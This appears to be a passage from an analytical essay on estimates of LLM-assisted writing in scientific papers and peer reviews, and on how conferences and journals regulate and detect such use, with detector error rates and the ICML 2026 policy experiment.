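Kobak's group has produced the highest estimate so far, with a method that needs no LLM reference texts. Holzwarth and colleagues took words that became unusually common after ChatGPT and extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to predict how often it would have appeared without LLMs. The word "these", for example, should have been in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 but was in 50%. The other 67% of abstracts would not have contained it, and 17 points' worth now did:

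(50 − 33) / (100 − 33) ≈ 25%

Authors must have used an LLM on at least 25% of abstracts. The true share is higher if some LLM-assisted abstracts lack the word. The group therefore counted texts that contain any of a large set of such words. Nearly every LLM-assisted text should contain at least one, so the group treated the result as an estimate instead of a minimum.

The estimate for full papers was 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. News reports rounded the last figure to 90%. In one of them, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, 王 (2026) writes that Kobak at first suspected a calculation error. The figure is high largely because a paper counts if an LLM was used on any part of it. When the group instead took a random 255-word passage from each paper, the estimate for December 2025 fell to 40%.

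Earlier, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* that at least 13.5% of 2024 biomedical abstracts were written with LLM assistance. The newer method gives an estimate of 31% for the same year, although for a somewhat different collection of abstracts.

Siler, in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), compared how densely such words occur in articles from before and after ChatGPT. The estimate for articles from four publishers rose from 36% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, with higher rates at lower-ranked institutions and young for-profit publishers. Holzwarth and colleagues consider the estimate too low because the calculation assumes that human and LLM-assisted articles never use the words at the same rate.

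Richard She reports a much lower figure in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, after running the detector Pangram on papers from 13 major journals. Of those published in 2025, 12.4% had at least one passage that the detector classed as AI-written. Nature's news section covered this result too, according to Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI* (2026). A paper in which an LLM tidied some sentences could easily count toward the 89% but not the 12.4%.

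| Study | Texts | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | LLM-modified sentences | 22.5% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts processed with an LLM, lower bound | 13.5% |
| Siler | Articles from four publishers, 2025 | Articles with LLM-like word use | 57% |
| She | Papers in 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | Papers with a passage that a detector classed as AI-written | 12.4% |
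| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, December 2025 | Papers with signs of LLM use in any main section | 89% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers, 2025 | Papers with an LLM trace in the main text | 54% |

The table's figures of 22.5% and 89% can't be read as a trend because its rows differ in field and unit as well as date. LLM use has certainly grown, though, since every group that repeated its own measurement over several years found an increase.

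Holzwarth and colleagues point out that Liang's method gave an estimate of 18% for computer science abstracts in early 2024, while another group with a similar method got 35%. They attribute the gap to the LLMs and instructions each group used to make its reference texts. Their own approach avoids this problem but relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable every year.

Saad and Ting's estimate of 54% for astronomy assumes that human vocabulary followed a particular course after 2020. Under another assumption, the estimate rises by as much as 26 points. It stayed at or above 36% in all their checks. They also found that the excess of telltale words in astronomy papers fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026 as authors adapted. A method that assumes a constant excess would count some of this decline as a fall in LLM use.

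## Conference and journal rules, and the return of individual detection

Conferences and journals wrote their first rules on LLMs before anyone had estimated how much LLM text they were receiving. Liang's group cites two of these early rules. In January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned LLM-generated text from papers unless it formed part of an experiment. The organisers explained in their *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* that authors could still use an LLM to edit their own writing. Because they knew LLM-generated text was hard to detect, they planned no automated checks and would investigate a paper only when someone raised a serious concern about it.

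The Science journals also started 2023 with a ban but reversed it that November. Authors could then include AI-written text if they disclosed the tool, its version and the full prompt, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Authors no longer have to disclose an LLM that edits their text for clarity or helps them gather references, according to a January 2026 editorial by Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, quoted in Simanaitis's *Resisting A.I. Slop* (2026). They must still declare one that drafts text, and they may not use AI to create figures. An LLM asked to improve clarity may well rewrite enough to raise α, so a high α among Science papers would not show that authors were breaking the rule.

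Publishers are generally stricter with reviewers, mainly because reviewers handle unpublished work. *Science* forbids reviewers to use generative AI at all, while PLOS and Wiley let them use it to translate or edit their own comments (Hoch, 2025, *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*). Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to polish a review they wrote themselves, but not share the manuscript with an AI tool (Panda, 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*). The ICMJE leaves the choice to each medical journal but asks reviewers to disclose any use (*Use of AI by Reviewers*).

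### The influence of Liang's estimates

The ICML and Science bans came before Liang's estimates, and the organisers of later conferences gave other reasons for their rules. ICLR based its 2026 policy on its code of ethics and did not mention Liang's work. ICML designed its 2026 rules around two surveys of its own reviewers.

Liang's estimates appear in research that conferences hosted. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) use the 10.6% estimate for ICLR 2024 to help justify a trial of AI feedback at the next year's conference. They misreport it as the share of reviewers who used an LLM, when it is a share of sentences. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite the range of 6.5% to 16.9% as background to an experiment at ICML 2026. These citations show that the estimates had some influence on what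 researchers studied, but not that they led any organiser to change a rule.

### ICLR 2026 and the cancer journals

ICLR's 2026 policy required authors and reviewers to disclose any LLM use and held them responsible for what they submitted. In November 2025, the detection company Pangram announced that 21% of the conference's reviews were fully AI-generated. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) write in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that the claim attracted wide attention and little scrutiny. ICLR's final count was 76,139 reviews, so 21% would be about 16,000. Unlike α, this figure counts labels on individual reviews, and each label could be used to accuse a reviewer.

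Pangram had also checked its detector on data from 2022. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) called the result impressive and said it supported the overall figure, but added that many people would not want to base decisions about individual reviews on it.

ICLR responded that it would use detectors to pick out papers and reviews for closer inspection by area chairs, the researchers who oversee the review of a group of papers. It would act against a paper only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Authors could confidentially report reviews that contained such errors, and the reviewers responsible risked having their own papers rejected. Plagiarism Today doubted that authors would report many, since AI reviews tend to be more positive and few authors would complain about a favourable one.

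ICLR later said it had run two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. The chairs were to treat the flag as one sign of low quality, much as they would treat a review's being very short. The organisers did not want to penalise reviewers whose judgements were sound but who had used an LLM to help write them. This is reasonable because a careless review harms authors whether a person or an LLM wrote it. But an area chair who sees the flag may read the review less charitably, so a detector error could still count against an honest reviewer.

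For papers, ICLR had evidence that people could check. Software searched for references to publications that did not exist, and at least three people examined every paper it flagged. The organisers rejected all papers confirmed to contain such references.

A ban on generative AI in reviewing had a brief effect at most at ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 29,544 reviewer comments submitted to these journals between 2021 and 2024. Detections fell in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban. Evanko and Di Natale describe a drop of more than 50%, but the counts they give, 46 and 34, show a fall of 26%. With counts this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The upward trend then resumed, and in 2024 they detected AI text in 348 comments,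 4.8% of that year's total and an average of 87 a quarter.

The detector could not distinguish generated reviews from translated or edited ones, though the ban covered all three. Evanko and Di Natale didn't need to identify any reviewer to answer their question, and they could also have answered it with a series of α estimates.

Disclosure rules for authors may have just as little effect. An analysis of papers published since 2023, reported by Physics World in March 2026, found no significant difference in AI use between journals with disclosure policies and those without. The researchers searched the full text of 75,000 papers and found that only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools.

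### Detector errors in enforcement

Many venues let reviewers polish their own text with an LLM but not generate a review. Organisers can enforce such a rule with a detector only if it can tell polished reviews from generated ones. Saha and colleagues tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, and three open-source ones. They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs produce more reviews of the same papers. Some were generated from only the paper and reviewing instructions, some expanded a human reviewer's main points, and some were human reviews with only the language polished. Including versions paraphrased to evade detection, the collection contained 50,156 reviews.

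Pangram identified 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and GPTZero 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the purely human reviews, and GPTZero labelled 1% of them as AI. Such a rule permits polished reviews, but Pangram classified 3.1% of them as AI rather than "mixed", and GPTZero 3.4%. The best open-source detector caught only 70% of the generated reviews and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the polished ones.

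These error rates are low, but conferences are large. Saha and colleagues point out that at the scale of NeurIPS 2025, with over 75,000 reviews, a false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean 75 wrongful accusations and a rate of 3% could mean 2,250. Those totals assume that every review complied with the rules. An invented conference with a more realistic mixture shows what Pangram's rates would mean:

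| Type of review | Number | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 15,000 | 14,745 |
| Human-written, polished by an LLM | 30,000 | 930 |
| Human-written, no LLM | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 75,000 | 15,675 |

Based on the labels, 20.9% of reviews are fully generated, while the true share is 20%. That is a close estimate for the conference as a whole, but punishing every reviewer whose review was labeled as fully generated would punish 930 of them unfairly. Pangram's 21% for ICLR may be less accurate, because the example leaves out reviews that an LLM expanded from a person's notes. Saha and colleagues think the ICLR figure probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement.

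Another method, which compared each review with several LLM-written reviews of the same paper, showed the same difference between groups and individuals. Average similarity scores differed between levels of AI assistance, but the scores overlapped so much that the method could not distinguish many polished reviews from generated ones.

Detectors have improved a great deal since Liang's 2023 test, in which they flagged most essays by non-native writers. An earlier evaluation that Saha and colleagues cite found that detectors missed up to 40% of fully generated reviews, far more than Pangram and GPTZero now do. The low error rate on human reviews may make these tools look more accurate than they are, since those reviews were public and the companies may have trained on them. But Evanko and Di Natale's tool wrongly flagged only 4 of 12,908 reviewer comments from before ChatGPT, and journals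 do not normally publish such comments, so it is less likely to have trained on them. Detectors still have serious trouble with text that mixes human and AI writing, though this may be partly because of how reviewers ask for polishing. Saha and colleagues found that an LLM may add new content if the reviewer uploads the paper or doesn't tell it to preserve the meaning, and detectors then label the result as AI more often.

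At least one venue has nevertheless acted largely on detector results. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review for substantial AI use. According to Saha and colleagues, the organisers used the detector Pangram to classify each paper in short passages and acted only when it flagged at least half of them. They also checked authors' declarations and submission patterns.

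Requiring many flagged passages makes it much rarer to flag a paper wrongly, if errors on individual passages are independent. If each of ten passages in a polished paper had a 3% chance of a false flag, the chance of six or more false flags would be about one in seven million. But the passages share an author, and a style that causes one false flag may cause them throughout the paper. Saha and colleagues say their data, which consist of short reviews, cannot show how strongly such errors are correlated.

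### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, then tried two parallel policies in 2026. One prohibited LLMs at every stage of reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, suggest points or draft the review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, about 40% of surveyed reviewers said that losing LLM writing help would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. But for 29.4% of the main-track papers, authors insisted on the full ban.

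Kim and colleagues, several of whom organised the conference, used this arrangement to run a randomised experiment. They randomly assigned the ban to 10% of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, and compared these papers with the rest.

| Outcome | Ban | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
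| Mean review length, characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only review length differed noticeably, by about 7%. Area chairs also rated the reviews slightly higher under limited use, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but controlling for length halved that gap.

In a second comparison, they randomly assigned a policy to reviewers who had accepted either one, then looked at 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. Scores and confidence were again almost identical. Reviews under limited use were 199 characters (roughly 5.5%) longer, and this time area chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally.

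The experiment tested policies, not LLM use itself, and many reviewers did not comply. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 respondents, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the limited-use policy admitted at least one prohibited use. They often mentioned workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. The researchers ran Pangram on a sample of reviews and estimated that 52.2% were human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the limited-use policy. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the figures were 48.2% and 35.4%.

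Pangram did not classify about half of the reviews written under a total ban as human-written. That share is far higher than the 22.5% of survey respondents who admitted using an LLM, but the survey was voluntary and excluded people the organisers had already caught. Treated as a corpus-level estimate, Pangram's results show that the ban reduced LLM use but did not come close to ending it.

Kim and colleagues argue that non-compliance alone cannot explain the near-zero effects, since the policies did change how much reviewers used LLMs. They did, but the change may have been small. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, the share of human-written reviews differed by only 13 percentage points between the policies. The confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071, so if the policies affected scores only through that 13-point gap, LLM use could raise a reviewer's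 score by half a point without the experiment detecting it. The survey suggests a gap in use of 69 percentage points, which would limit the possible effect to about a tenth of a point on the review score. The experiment is therefore good evidence for organisers that choosing between these two policies hardly affects which papers are accepted, but weaker evidence about what an LLM does to a review.

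The organisers also enforced the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports 795 reviews in which 506 people had used an LLM after agreeing not to. The organisers did not use generic AI-text detectors, and a person checked every case. They calculated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting papers, and ICML rejected their 497 submissions.

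This evidence is much stronger than a detector's label, and the reviewers had explicitly accepted the rule. The organisers did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Rejecting a reviewer's paper still penalised coauthors who may have known nothing about the review. The penalty also reached only a small part of the problem. About 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban were flagged, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may catch only the most careless violations.

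### Disclosure, refusal and feedback

PREreview, a platform where researchers publish reviews of preprints, requires reviewers to disclose some uses of AI but does not punish them for those uses. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, sets out the October 2026 policy. Reviewers who use AI to come up with ideas or to structure a review must declare it, and the platform then labels the review "AI-supported". They need not declare occasional polishing of a few sentences, because PREreview does not want readers to hold such a declaration against people writing in a second language. Reviewers who fail to make a required declaration break the code of conduct.

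Declaring AI use still puts reviewers at a disadvantage. PREreview does not add AI-supported reviews to a reviewer's record on ORCID, a registry that credits researchers for their work, so a reviewer who wants credit has a reason not to declare AI use. People who use AI to translate or clean up all their reviews must also declare it, which most affects the second-language writers the policy is meant to protect. A corpus-level estimate could show how much AI use goes undeclared, provided the estimate and the declarations count the same kinds of assistance. To act against someone who has not declared AI use, PREreview needs evidence about that person. It says it will investigate signs such as several long reviews with the same structure appearing within a short time.

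Reviewers can also refuse to review papers that seem to be mostly AI-written. In *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, Hullman and Siddiq (2026) argue that reviewers volunteer scarce expert judgement and may reserve it for papers that clearly reflect the authors' own judgement. They do not treat AI prose as proof that authors were uninvolved. They ask reviewers to have reasonable grounds and to know the limits of their evidence, and say that a lasting solution should not depend heavily on detecting AI prose.

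One mistaken refusal does little harm, since an editor can invite another reviewer. But if many reviewers adopt the commitment and distrust the same phrases, they would repeatedly refuse to review the same authors' work. Researchers can use α to see how common LLM-modified prose has become in their field, but a reviewer who refuses a paper needs evidence about that paper.

The ICLR 2025 trial of optional AI feedback avoided the question of authorship. Thakkar and colleagues, who include Zou but not Liang, built a system of five LLMs to look for vague criticisms, points that the paper already addressed and unprofessional remarks. The system sent its suggestions privately, and its designers did not want it to add new ideas to the review. Reviewers revised 27% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in a randomly chosen control group. Researchers who did not know which version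 was revised found the revised reviews more informative. Discussions between authors and reviewers were also longer in the feedback group.

Reviews selected for feedback, including those that nobody revised, grew on average by only 14 words more than reviews in the control group. Reviewers who submitted early were also more likely to revise, so the system probably helped least with the late reviews, in which Liang's group had found more LLM text. An estimate of α could help organisers decide where such support is needed, and they could offer it without proving who wrote a review.

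King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, challenge the assumption, shared by all of these approaches and the bans, that a person's judgement is worth protecting. They found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even when editors and authors had judged the human reviews unusually good. Other comparisons they cite are mixed. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at BMJ Open, while two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. If King and Worthington are right, a rule that allows only polishing may deprive authors of better criticism. Conferences can offer that criticism openly. In 2026 AAAI, another large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977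 papers.
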